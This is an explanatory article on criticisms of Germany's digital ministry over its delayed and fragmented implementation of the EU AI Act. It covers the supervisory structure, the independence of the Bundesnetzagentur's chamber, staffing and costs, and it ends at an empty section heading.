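# Criticisms of Germany's Digital Ministry (BMDS) over AI regulation

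## The ministry, its powers and the late German AI law

Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS) is in charge of digital policy and is led by Karsten Wildberger of the centre-right CDU. It drafted the law that determines who in Germany enforces the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. Opposition parties, business associations and civil society groups have criticised both the law and the ministry. The law appeared almost a year after an EU deadline, and critics have complained about the delay. They have also objected to the number of authorities that share supervision, questioned the main supervisor's independence and staffing, and attacked the ministry's support for looser EU rules.

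### What the AI Act asks of Germany

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It prohibits some practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Providers and users of high-risk systems, for instance in credit scoring, recruitment or policing, must meet strict requirements, and transparency rules apply to some other systems. As an EU regulation, the Act binds companies and public bodies directly.

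According to the introduction to the federal government's bill, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), each member state had to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market or in use and can act against violations, while notifying authorities approve the testing bodies that assess certain systems before they go on sale. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the country's central contact point.

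Germany implements the AI Act through a law known as KI-MIG. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy, telecoms, post and rail, the market surveillance authority unless the law names another. It also creates a central complaints office there and sets rules for fines. The law adds no duties for companies or citizens, so its delay gave nobody extra time to comply with the AI Act. But for almost a year after the deadline, Germany had no authority responsible for checking compliance with the rules already in force.

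### How the law came to be late

Chancellor Friedrich Merz created the BMDS by decree on 6 May 2025, the day he took office. Under the previous government, digital affairs had shared a ministry with transport. That government lost its majority in November 2024, which led to an early election in February 2025. When Wildberger started work as digital minister, 278 of the 366 days between the AI Act's entry into force and the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to name enforcement authorities had passed. The Act's bans had already applied since 2 February 2025.

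Even an unopposed German bill takes time to pass. The government first sends it to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the governments of the 16 federal states (the Länder), which normally has six weeks to comment. The bill then goes to the Bundestag, the elected parliament, which debates, amends and adopts it, and afterwards back to the Bundesrat. Some laws need the Bundesrat's consent. The KI-MIG does not, but the Bundesrat can still call a mediation committee of both chambers and then lodge an objection, which the Bundestag can override. Completing these steps in 88 days would have been very tight, even if the minister had had a finished draft on the first day.

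The draft law from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025. Its introduction gives 2 August 2025, 40 days earlier, as the deadline for member states to complete their implementing legislation. A public consultation followed and drew 57 responses, according to *EU AI Act Implementation* (2026).

The cabinet approved a revised bill in February 2026, almost certainly on the 11th. That was a Wednesday, the cabinet's usual meeting day, and the digital industry association Bitkom wrote in a press release dated 11 February, *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), that the cabinet had decided "today". *EU AI Act Implementation* also gives the 11th. KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a note from an association of AI companies to its members, gives 10 February.

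Two days later the government sent the bill to the Bundesrat and marked it as especially urgent (Bundesrat 2026). This label lets a government send a bill to the Bundestag after three weeks without waiting for the Bundesrat's opinion. Merz did so on 9 March. The Bundestag held its first debate on 20 March, and its digital committee heard ten experts on 23 March, four days before the Bundesrat settled its opinion.

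The committee did not hold its final session until 10 June, eleven weeks after the hearing. According to its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, amended the bill to require a first evaluation of the new structures within 18 months and to add a joint committee of federal and Länder authorities and a non-public register for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. SPD members told the committee that authorities and companies had tried out the planned procedures in a practice check. The Greens complained that the amendments came at short notice and took up too little of what the experts had said.

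The Bundestag adopted the amended bill shortly before ten in the evening on 11 June 2026. According to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*, the coalition voted in favour and the AfD, Greens and Left voted against. The Left had abstained in committee the day before. The official minutes of the Bundestag (2026) give no party votes, so it is unclear whether the Left moved from abstaining to opposing the bill overnight or the news report simplified its position.

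A proposal in the Bundesrat to call the mediation committee for a fundamental revision of the law failed on 10 July 2026, according to the voting record published by the state of Lower Saxony (Niedersachsen, 2026). The Bundesrat let the law pass the same day (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The law was promulgated in the federal law gazette on 28 July (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), five days before the AI Act's general application date of 2 August.

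| Period | Days | Who had the matter in hand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act in force (1 August 2024) to creation of the BMDS (6 May 2025) | 278 | Previous government |
| To the EU deadline (2 August 2025) | 88 | BMDS |
| To the ministry draft (11 September 2025) | 40 | BMDS |
| To the cabinet decision (11 February 2026) | 153 | BMDS and other ministries, with a public consultation |
| To the Bundestag vote (11 June 2026) | 120 | Bundestag, with comments from the Bundesrat |
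| To promulgation (28 July 2026) | 47 | Bundesrat, then signature and printing |

The law was promulgated 360 days after the deadline. The cabinet did not agree on a bill until 193 days after the deadline. The government is responsible for that part of the delay, and the ministry alone is responsible for the first 40 days. Most of the remaining time was spent in the Bundestag, where the governing coalition's majority set the timetable.

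### What the critics say the delay cost

AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that studies automated decision-making, says that without an authority nobody could effectively enforce the bans and people had nowhere to take complaints. On 2 February 2026, exactly a year after the bans took effect, the government more or less confirmed that no authority was in place. Answering questions from the AfD, a far-right opposition party, it wrote in *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that the Bundesnetzagentur did not yet have any tasks under the AI Act because the law assigning them was still in the making.

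The critics are right that enforcement was missing, but it is unproven that this caused harm. Other laws still applied, above all data protection law, and a regulator could still have used them against many of the forbidden practices. No one can count the violations that went unpunished, because the office that would have collected the complaints did not exist. The EU was also responsible for part of the gap, since it did not require any member state to have an authority between February and August 2025.

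Businesses had different concerns. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, says companies lacked contacts and that Germany might name testing bodies too late. Bitkom executive Susanne Dehmel was more polite in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), published on the day of the Bundestag vote, and welcomed a legal framework that companies had "long awaited".

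The government can partly answer the criticism about contacts for companies, because the Bundesnetzagentur opened an AI service desk in July 2025, before the deadline and without waiting for the law. By 26 January 2026 its web pages had drawn 50,556 views and it had received about 90 enquiries, including 50 from companies and 5 from public authorities. Of these 55, sixteen concerned the AI Act in general and eleven concerned AI literacy, the duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with. However, companies could not get a binding decision or certainty about which authority would later inspect them. Fifty company enquiries in half a year is also few for an economy of Germany's size, though this may reflect how few of the Act's duties applied at the time as much as any failing of the desk.

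The point about testing bodies looks stronger. Under the KI-MIG, a notifying authority has to check each body against the AI Act's requirements and then report it to the European Commission and the other member states. The approval takes effect only if none of them objects. This process could not begin under the KI-MIG before the law existed. Wildberger made the same argument when he urged the Bundestag to act in a speech on 20 March, which the government published as *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026). He said that with the authorities in place, notifications and conformity assessments could start on time. One small benefit of the delay was that the committee could already adjust the bill in June to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU regulation of July 2026 that amends and simplifies the AI Act.

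The Greens criticised the delay most strongly. In an October 2025 motion they called on the government to speed up implementation, and in June 2026 they told the committee it was incomprehensible that the bill had reached parliament only in March. According to the Bundestag report on the motion, the committee recommended rejecting it, with CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voting for rejection, the Greens voting against and the Left abstaining. The full chamber rejected the motion on the evening it passed the law. The Left called the new supervisory structures overdue. The Greens' timeline is accurate but starts late. They were in the previous government and held the economics ministry until May 2025, so they share responsibility for some of the first 278 days, as does the SPD, which was in both governments.

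### The ministry's explanation

Wildberger did not explain the delay in his March speech to the Bundestag. He said that the regulation was already in force and now required Germany to name its authorities, and that the bill would quickly give companies legal clarity. He defended the bill's design at some length, saying it drew on existing agencies, avoided a costly new "super-authority" and added no rules beyond those of the EU. In February, he had promised to implement the European requirements "with maximum openness to innovation", as Table.Media reported in *AI oversight in Germany* (2026). The bill's introduction also repeats the deadline of 2 August 2025 without mentioning that Germany missed it.

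Wildberger opened the speech with a young founder from Munich whose first customer was an American company. He said this was because the legal framework had come faster in the United States and implementation was simpler there. The example may work as an argument for light regulation, but it also supports his critics' case, because the law he was responsible for was then more than seven months late.

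### Shared oversight and borrowed money

One possible defence is that the BMDS controls less than its name suggests. According to the February reply to the AfD, Merz's decree divided oversight of the Bundesnetzagentur between two ministries. In digital policy, the BMDS has technical oversight (*Fachaufsicht*), supervising how the agency carries out its tasks. The Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy has staff oversight (*Dienstaufsicht*), which covers personnel and the running of the agency. The agency therefore answers to the BMDS for the substance of its AI work, except that an independent chamber handles sensitive uses such as law enforcement and takes no instructions.

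Funding is split in a similar way. The Bundesnetzagentur's budget is in the economics ministry's section of the federal budget. According to the Bundesregierung's bill, the BMDS is to fund the agency's AI work from its own section, while the posts come from the section of "the responsible ministry", which the passage does not name. The government estimated the agency's cost at about €6.2 million a year for staff and overheads, including some new posts, and another €6.3 million a year for IT systems, a test laboratory for new AI applications and similar items. It expected public administration as a whole to face costs of about €49 million a year, two thirds of them for the Länder and municipalities. The BMDS does not control their spending, and their governments raised objections of their own.

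Nine months after the BMDS was created, the government said it could not yet give a final figure for the ministry's resources because the ministry was still being set up. It was replying to the AfD, which had asked what staff and funds were available for oversight of the Bundesnetzagentur. The AfD also asked whether the agency could fully carry out its digital mandates under these conditions, and the government answered only "yes". That answer is odd in the case of the AI Act, because the agency had no mandate under it at that point.

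Other ministries and their agencies also have roles under the law. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act with a system for administering taxes, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree within a set period, the finance ministry takes over the case and so supervises its own tax administration. BaFin, the financial regulator in the same ministry's portfolio, supervises most AI in banking and insurance. The Federal Office for Information Security, in the interior ministry's portfolio, approves testing bodies for biometric systems until a permanent authority is in place. An occupational safety institute under the labour ministry passes German warnings about unlawful or dangerous AI systems to Brussels.

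### Did the overlaps cause the delay?

Talks between the ministries probably account for some of the five months between the digital ministry's draft and the cabinet decision. In the September 2025 draft, officials left the section on costs empty, with a note in square brackets that the ministries still had to discuss it. They still needed figures from BaFin, the information security office, the Länder and the municipalities. A cabinet bill must include such figures, so the talks had to finish before the cabinet could decide.

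Several changes between the September draft and the February version affected other ministries' responsibilities. The paragraph listing the market surveillance authorities gained a right of consent for the finance ministry. BaFin's remit grew from high-risk systems to all AI systems directly connected with regulated financial business, and the occupational safety institute gained a role in advising on AI built into certain products. These points had to be negotiated, which took time. But the digital ministry was also working through 57 consultation responses in the same months, and neither version shows who asked for what or how long agreement took. The overlaps probably delayed the law by weeks, but it would be a guess to say they delayed it by months.

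The overlaps explain the other periods less well. There was no draft to dispute until 11 September, 128 days after the BMDS was created, and the simpler explanation for that period is that the ministry was new. It did not publish a complete organisation chart until 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the draft. The overlaps had little visible effect in the Bundestag, where the five other committees that had to give an opinion on the bill all did so on 10 June, the same day as the digital committee.

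The delay also affected the law's content. The government had considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly through a treaty between the federation and the Länder. In February 2026 it told the AfD that the main argument against this was that the process could not be completed within the legal period for implementation. That period had ended six months earlier. In March Wildberger gave the Bundestag a different reason for not centralising further, namely the limits of constitutional law.

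## The dispute over dividing AI supervision among many authorities

The government gave a constitutional reason for only part of the structure that Wildberger defended. It said the constitution was why the Länder should supervise their own police forces, schools and other public bodies. But it left AI in products to the authorities that already check those products, many of them run by the Länder, because it thought this was better policy. Critics have objected to both decisions.

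### Who supervises what

Section 2 of the KI-MIG lists the exceptions to the Bundesnetzagentur's role as default supervisor. They depend on what the AI system is built into, who uses it and for what purpose.

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Any system without a special rule, such as recruitment software in a private company | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in certain products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys | The authority that already checks the product, usually in the Länder |
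| AI directly connected with regulated financial business | BaFin, with a few exceptions |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Media regulators under Land law |
| AI that a Land's own public bodies supply or use | An authority chosen by that Land |
| High-risk AI in sensitive federal uses such as law enforcement | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |

Within its field, each authority enforces the AI Act's bans, the duties for high-risk systems and the transparency rules.

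A single bank can therefore have two AI supervisors. BaFin supervises the system that scores customers' creditworthiness, because lending is regulated financial business. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the software that the same bank uses to select job applicants. If a Land's police force uses a face recognition system, an authority of that Land supervises it, while the independent chamber supervises the same system at the Federal Police. People can send complaints to the Bundesnetzagentur without knowing which authority is responsible, and it has to forward the complaint and tell them who is dealing with it.

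If the bank challenges a BaFin order about its credit scoring in court, it has to comply while the case is pending. The KI-MIG contains no such rule for orders from the Bundesnetzagentur about the bank's recruitment software.

In its opinion of 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat called for BaFin to have a wider role at banks (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). It pointed out that banks also use AI in risk management and internal control, where the link to lending is less direct, and feared constant questions about who was responsible. The government replied that the AI Act requires a direct connection, that most cases are clear and that BaFin should not have to become an expert in hiring. This reply is convincing for recruitment but less so for risk management, which the AI Act's recitals mention when explaining why financial supervisors should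 oversee AI.

### AI in products

The Länder objected to the plans for supervising AI in products before the cabinet had agreed on a bill. On 17 October 2025 the Bundesrat (2025) adopted a resolution, initiated by Baden-Württemberg, that called on the federal government to supervise AI in medical devices and other products itself. It also asked the government to push for centralisation at EU level when the European rules were next changed.

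The Bundesrat's main argument was that few inspectors understand AI, and that if every Land needed some, the Länder would compete for them with companies, the federal government and each other. The AI Act requires authorities to have enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The Bundesrat expected that the Länder would be unable to prove they had enough such staff. It also considered the work new, since the inspectors who check medical devices had not been responsible for fundamental rights before.

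The government replied after five months, in a response the BMDS sent on 23 March 2026. In it, the Bundesregierung (2026) called its structure a "hybrid approach". Companies would keep the authority they already knew, which would now also check their AI, as many in the affected industries had asked. Authorities without AI experts could get help from the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. A week later, in its reply to the Bundesrat's opinion on the bill, the government added that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product it is part of. This is a good argument, because the same software error may be harmless in a toy and fatal in a ventilator.

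The government and the Länder both said they wanted to avoid duplicate structures, but they meant different things. The government wanted to spare manufacturers from dealing with one authority for a device and another for the AI inside it. The Länder wanted to avoid having up to 16 administrations each build up the same expertise. The government's solution is simpler for manufacturers but places much of the burden on the Länder.

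The AI Act gives this task to the existing product authorities by default but lets member states choose others. In March the Bundesrat asked the federal government to use this option. The government refused, but did not claim that the constitution prevented the change. It also rejected a smaller request to let the Bundesnetzagentur alone enforce the AI Act's bans, because it wanted companies to have one authority for all the rules in their sector.

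The EU has since taken machinery out of this group. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, requirements for high-risk AI in machines are to come mainly through the EU's machinery regulation. The Bundestag therefore amended the bill so that the coordination centre can still help the authorities that inspect machines.

### The Länder's police, schools and tax offices

The ministry's draft of September 2025 would have put the Bundesnetzagentur in charge of supervising AI in the Länder's public bodies as well. At least one Land objected during the consultation that the federal government had no constitutional power to do this. The February bill gave the task to the Länder, and the Bundesrat then complained that supervision would be fragmented. The two objections don't necessarily conflict, because the Bundesrat decides by majority and its position need not match that of every Land. A Land can also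 want central supervision while insisting on a proper legal basis for it.

The Bundesrat warned that Land authorities might interpret the AI Act differently, examine the same systems several times and compete for the same few specialists. It was particularly worried about the police, who might have to wait while authorities coordinated their assessments. It also reminded Merz that he and the heads of the Länder governments had agreed on 4 December 2025 to pool the enforcement of EU regulations, and that their agreement specifically mentioned the AI Act.

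The best example came from the tax offices. The Länder develop tax software together in a programme called KONSENS, in which one Land writes a program and all 16 use it. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could examine the same AI system and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the Land that developed the system should decide for all 16, provided the other Länder used it unchanged. German tax law already has a similar rule for data protection.

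The government said it would examine this proposal and another that would have let the federation and individual Länder transfer supervision to a federal authority by treaty. Neither is in the KI-MIG. The government never explained what was wrong with the tax proposal, which would have left supervision with the Länder and so avoided the main constitutional problem. The Länder may still be able to agree on something similar among themselves, but the government said only that it had not conclusively examined whether they could.

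On the wider question, the government saw "considerable" constitutional concerns about a federal authority supervising the public bodies of the Länder. It also cited the ban on mixed administration (*Mischverwaltung*), which keeps federal and Land administration separate so that responsibility for decisions remains clear. In the government's view, this ban prevents the Bundesnetzagentur from making binding decisions for a Land authority. For the same reason, it refused to give the Länder an extra year to prepare, since the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to supervise their public bodies in the meantime.

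This answer is partly persuasive. The Bundesrat proposed a treaty and mentioned a constitutional amendment, which suggests that it also had doubts about centralising supervision through an ordinary law. But in September the ministry had planned to do that, so it cannot have regarded the constitution as an obvious obstacle then. A constitutional concern about imposing central supervision also does not justify leaving out a clause that would have let Länder agree to it.

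The government largely conceded the point about the police. It repeated the Bundesrat's warning that delays in assessing AI systems could endanger police work, and welcomed close coordination between the authorities.

### What it costs the Länder

The government estimated that the law would cost the Länder and their municipalities €33.1 million a year, plus a one-off €28,000 for setup. That averages about €2.1 million a year and a one-off €1,750 for each Land. The Bundesrat said the one-off figure was unrealistic, since the Länder would need new IT, staff and record-keeping. It also said the Länder had not had enough time to produce reliable figures for the surveys in October 2025 and January 2026.

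The government saw no concrete reason to doubt its figures, which it had extrapolated from a survey of Länder that accounted for 76.5 percent of all market surveillance work by the Länder. That may be a reasonable way to estimate the cost of checking products, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of supervising police forces and schools, a new task that first appeared in the February bill. Some of the set-up costs may be included in the annual figure, but €1,750 would hardly pay for a few days of an IT consultant's time, let alone a new supervisory structure.

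The Länder also wanted the federal government to pay. It refused, citing the constitutional rule that the federation and the Länder each bear the costs of their own tasks, and added that the duty to supervise AI came mainly from the EU. The government's reading of the rule is normal, but it is somewhat circular for products, since supervising them is a task of the Länder partly because the federal government decided not to take it over.

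### What businesses welcomed and what they feared

Business associations were more positive about the structure than the Länder were. On the day of the cabinet decision, Bitkom called the network of authorities around the Bundesnetzagentur pragmatic. Pawelczyk (2026), its expert at the Bundestag hearing, described the structure in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* as complex but welcome, given the EU deadlines and Germany's division of powers.

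Bitkom objected mainly to the rule on the Länder's public bodies, which it feared would create 16 differing regimes. It preferred a uniform national solution that respected the constitution. Failing that, it wanted binding coordination and a lead authority for companies that several authorities supervise at once. In June Bitkom (2026) again welcomed the law but said the real test would be applying it uniformly in all 16 Länder.

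The KI-Bundesverband, the association of AI companies, took a similar position in its *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It praised the coordination centre as the first clear contact for companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, but warned that a company selling AI to schools across Germany might have to negotiate with 16 authorities.

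Its board member Kilian (2026) argues more carefully in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* that a company may formally answer to only one supervisor but still face conflicting demands if Land authorities ask different things of the police forces or schools that buy its product. This would be hardest for small companies, and Germany has about 400 firms that specialise in technology for the public sector.

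Kilian welcomed the roles of the Bundesnetzagentur and BaFin, which already has experience examining AI components in banks' credit risk models. Kilian was more critical of the media regulators, writing that they had so far built up little visible technical expertise in AI and that their resources varied greatly between the Länder.

In the DIHK's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the chambers of commerce agreed in principle with the government on using existing sector authorities for products. However, they found parts of the structure opaque and feared that responsibilities would overlap for companies whose products fall under different authorities.

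One of their examples was a clause about financial firms that BaFin does not supervise. Trade media had discussed whether it made local trade offices and chambers of commerce responsible for AI used by insurance and loan brokers. The DIHK considered this reading wrong, but estimated that under it there would be at least 450 more supervisors, some in municipalities with little more than 1,000 inhabitants. The chambers had an interest in the question, since they would have been among the 450. The Bundestag settled the matter by stating that the clause does not apply to these brokers, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the AI they use.

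The AfD rejected the whole structure, telling the committee that the law created a bloated new bureaucracy and split responsibility between six federal authorities and 16 in the Länder. The figure of 16 is probably too low, because a Land can have separate authorities for products, media and its own public bodies. CDU/CSU replied, as Wildberger had in March, that the law used existing structures. The AfD has a point about fragmentation, but much of it arises because the government tried to limit new bureaucracy by using existing authorities.

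### Coordination without binding decisions

Almost everyone who worried about fragmentation looked to the coordination centre (KoKIVO) for a remedy. Under the KI-MIG, it helps other authorities with complex decisions when they ask, coordinates their work and seeks uniform answers to legal questions that affect several sectors. It cannot instruct a Land authority, and Pawelczyk pointed out that it therefore cannot prevent duplicate or contradictory action against a company.

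The Bundesrat wanted to move towards "one checks for all" (*Einer prüft für Alle*), a system in which authorities accept each other's examinations. It asked that the centre study whether this could become binding. The government refused, partly because the centre would then be evaluating a structure it belongs to.

Kilian suggested a milder solution, which Parliament did not adopt. The Bundesnetzagentur would normally draft a common interpretation through the centre, and any Land authority that departed from it would have to notify the centre and publish its reasons. Kilian argued that data protection in Germany had shown that voluntary coordination can achieve little. Because each Land authority would still make its own decisions, this proposal seems easier to reconcile with the ban on mixed administration than binding instructions would be.

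Instead, the Bundestag allowed the centre to offer training and publish recommendations on its own initiative. It also added the joint committee of federal and Länder authorities, where members can discuss real cases. Neither the recommendations nor the discussions are binding. The law says only that the centre "can" set up the committee, although the explanation of the amendment assumes it will. These changes should help authorities that want to agree, but they provide no way to settle disputes.

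Parliament did more about transparency. The Bundesnetzagentur now has to list the responsible authorities and their contact details on its website. The explanation of the amendment suggests a chart showing who is responsible for what, much as Bitkom had requested.

### The failed call for mediation and the planned reviews

These changes did not satisfy the Bundesrat's digital committee, which on 26 June 2026 recommended calling the mediation committee to revise the law fundamentally. According to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), the digital committee welcomed the attempt to implement the AI Act as leanly as possible but rejected transferring supervision to the Länder, both for products and for their own public bodies. It expected the government to examine every constitutional route to central supervision, including a treaty and Article 87(3) of the constitution, which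 allows the federation to create new federal authorities in areas where it can legislate.

The plenary did not follow the committee on 10 July. The Bundesrat gave no reasons in its published decision, but mediation would have delayed the law further, and the AI Act's general application date was about three weeks away. The plenary had called for central supervision in March, and the July decision does not mean that the Länder had changed their minds about the structure.

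The KI-MIG took effect on 29 July, and the Bundesnetzagentur announced the same day that it was taking up its new role. The Länder became responsible for supervising their own public bodies at the same time. The law lets each Land choose the authority that does this and sets no deadline for choosing. If a Land has not named one, the Bundesnetzagentur may have nowhere to forward a complaint about that Land's police or schools.

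The 18-month review that parliament added is due by the end of January 2028, and a second by the end of July 2029. The original bill required only a review within three years, which the DIHK had criticised as too late. The first review covers the authorities' practical experience and how well they work together. The second must also consider the views of companies, consumer groups and other organisations, and whether the authorities have enough money and staff. The government will carry out both reviews itself and report to the Bundestag, even though it had argued that the coordination centre was too closely involved to evaluate the supervisory structure.

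## Independence, staffing and rights in the new AI supervision

One body in the structure that the government will review, the independent chamber (UKIM) at the Bundesnetzagentur, must be independent of the government. It supervises high-risk AI in sensitive federal uses: law enforcement, migration and border control, the justice system and elections. Critics say that the chamber's design breaks EU law, that the Bundesnetzagentur has too few staff for its AI work, and that the KI-MIG does little for people affected by AI systems.

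### Who sits in the chamber

The Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents make up the chamber, which the president chairs and which decides by majority. The agency's advisory board proposes candidates for these posts, but the federal government has the final say, according to *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, AlgorithmWatch's statement for the Bundestag hearing (Sombetzki, 2026).

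Under the federal government's bill, the chamber is completely independent and neither seeks nor accepts instructions. It uses the agency's staff and money, and employees answer only to its three members while working for it. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027. However, its members keep their other jobs. The BMDS oversees their work when they deal with a company's recruitment software, but nobody oversees it when they deal with face recognition at the Federal Police.

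The law limits the chamber's power over the police. The AI Act allows some uses of face recognition only under strict conditions and with prior authorisation. The chamber can examine the system, but not whether the police met those conditions in a particular case. If it concludes that a law enforcement authority has broken the AI Act, the chamber must, before acting, let the authority's oversight body comment. With other public bodies, a supervisor can skip this step in an emergency.

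### Does the chamber comply with EU law?

The legal objection is based on Article 74(8) of the AI Act. For these sensitive uses, member states must assign supervision either to a data protection authority or to another authority designated under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for policing and criminal justice. Those articles require complete independence, a separate public budget, and members with the necessary qualifications, particularly in data protection. The Bundesnetzagentur is not a data protection authority, so the chamber is lawful only if it meets these conditions.

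In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Botta (2026), a legal scholar whom the committee heard, questions whether the chamber is an authority at all. Its members, office and money all come from the Bundesnetzagentur, so it looks more like a department of the agency.

Even if the chamber is an authority, the German text of Article 74(8) may cover only authorities that a state had already set up under the directive, not one created for the AI Act. Botta concedes that other language versions can be read more broadly. But a new authority would still have to meet the directive's conditions, and Botta finds that the chamber fails two of them because it has no budget of its own and no law requires its members to know anything about data protection. These are the most serious objections because they do not depend on the interpretation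 of an ambiguous phrase.

Sombetzki also doubts the members' expertise, noting that one vice-president is responsible only for energy. The head of the agency's digital services unit, by contrast, must by law have relevant qualifications and experience. Sombetzki would prefer the data protection authorities to do the supervision. The Bundestag elects the federal data protection commissioner, who has a separate section in the federal budget. Sombetzki's objection to the government's final say over the chamber's members is weaker, since the directive allows governments to appoint the members of data protection authorities through a transparent procedure.

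Others were more cautious. The Bundesrat wrote that the chamber "could" be incompatible with the AI Act and asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities, partly to avoid EU infringement proceedings. The Left told the committee that the chamber probably failed the Act's independence requirements because the agency's leadership runs it, so the party abstained. At a Science Media Center briefing before the cabinet decision, law professor Philipp Hacker called the chamber "possibly" contrary to EU law. He said many member states had left these areas to data protection authorities and that Germany was more of an exception.

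In a three-sentence reply to the Bundesrat, published by the Bundestag, the government said that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that the solution did not breach EU law, and that the completely independent chamber met the requirements of Articles 41 to 44. The reply addresses outside instructions but not the chamber's budget or its members' expertise.

Hacker suggested a practical reason for the ministry's choice. Using the data protection authorities would have split up supervision, because Germany has a federal commissioner and 17 authorities in the Länder, while France can rely on one central authority. That was a good reason in September 2025, when the ministry's draft had the chamber supervise Land authorities too. It became much weaker in February, when the bill left supervision of those authorities to the Länder, because the federal commissioner alone could have supervised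 the rest.

The Greens proposed moving the chamber into an independent unit like the one for digital services, as part of a 21-point motion to the digital committee in June 2026. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD rejected the motion, while the Greens and the Left voted for it. Parliament left the chamber as it was, and Botta still criticized parts of the supervisory structure in an interview in iRights.Lab's *prompt/ august 2026* (2026).

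Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question definitively. The European Commission could bring the case through infringement proceedings, or a German court could refer the question, for example if a company challenged an order against its border control software. If the critics are right, the government has created a legal risk for companies and authorities that rely on the chamber's decisions.

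### Ministerial oversight and fines

Botta sees a wider problem in the Bundesnetzagentur's ordinary AI work. The AI Act requires all supervisory authorities to act independently and impartially, and legal scholars disagree about whether this means complete independence. If it does, the BMDS's oversight of the agency is unlawful too. Botta does not want to free every authority from government control, because voters could then no longer influence them through parliament and ministers. He advised seeking clarification in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus instead.

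Botta also objects that the KI-MIG exempts public bodies from fines. EU data protection law lets member states decide "whether and to what extent" authorities can face fines. The AI Act leaves open only the extent, so in Botta's view some fines must be possible. The difference in wording favours Botta's reading, although a government could reply that the extent can be zero. Parliament kept the exemption, so the chamber cannot fine the federal authorities it supervises.

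### How many people will do the work?

AlgorithmWatch and the consumer federation vzbv both criticised a steep cut in the planned staff at the Bundesnetzagentur, but gave different figures. AlgorithmWatch's Sombetzki counted only specialists, while vzbv's statement for the hearing, *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (Blinn 2026), also included support staff.

| Bundesnetzagentur | Draft of August 2025 | Bill of February 2026 |
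|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts | 99.7 | 33.2 |
| Support posts | 29.3 | 9.8 |
| All posts | 129 | 43 |
| Yearly staff costs for specialist tasks | €9.79 million | €3.68 million |

The bill kept almost exactly a third of the posts in both groups. This looks more like an across-the-board cut than a new calculation for each task, although staff costs fell slightly less, by 62 percent. The agency lost responsibility for supervising the Länder's public bodies and a default role in approving testing bodies, but those tasks would have had to make up two thirds of the workload to justify the cut.

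The AfD, by contrast, criticised the same 43 posts as excessive and cited the law's estimated cost of €49 million a year. The Bundesnetzagentur accounts for only about a quarter of that sum. According to the federal government's bill, three other federal bodies need another 26 posts between them, half of them at the Federal Office for Information Security. The data protection commissioner needs about €1 million a year.

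The Greens told the committee that resources were lacking, and their motion called for enough posts, filled promptly. The Left also demanded enough staff and expertise at all the authorities involved. Blinn compared the 43 posts with the 99 the government had planned at the same agency for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Blinn argued that AI supervision should need more people because it is more technical. The comparison is imperfect because many other authorities share the work on AI, but the Bundesnetzagentur also has to coordinate them.

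Planned posts may not be filled. On 1 January 2026, the agency's telecoms division had the equivalent of 34 full-time employees working on supervision under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act combined, according to figures the government gave the Bundestag. That is about a third of what the government had planned for the Digital Services Act alone.

The 43 posts may also never be created. The bill left the details to future budget negotiations. Four weeks after the law took effect, Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. Moraht counted the AI Act among the new tasks and called the gap between posts and calculated need huge.

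Hiring is another obstacle. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI who also spoke at the Bundestag hearing, said at the Science Media Center briefing that public employers put IT experts on the same pay grade as grammar school teachers, often in temporary jobs. The ministry presents its law as friendly to innovation, but Hacker warned that a poorly funded authority is not good for business because it can no longer advise companies.

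### A public register of the state's AI

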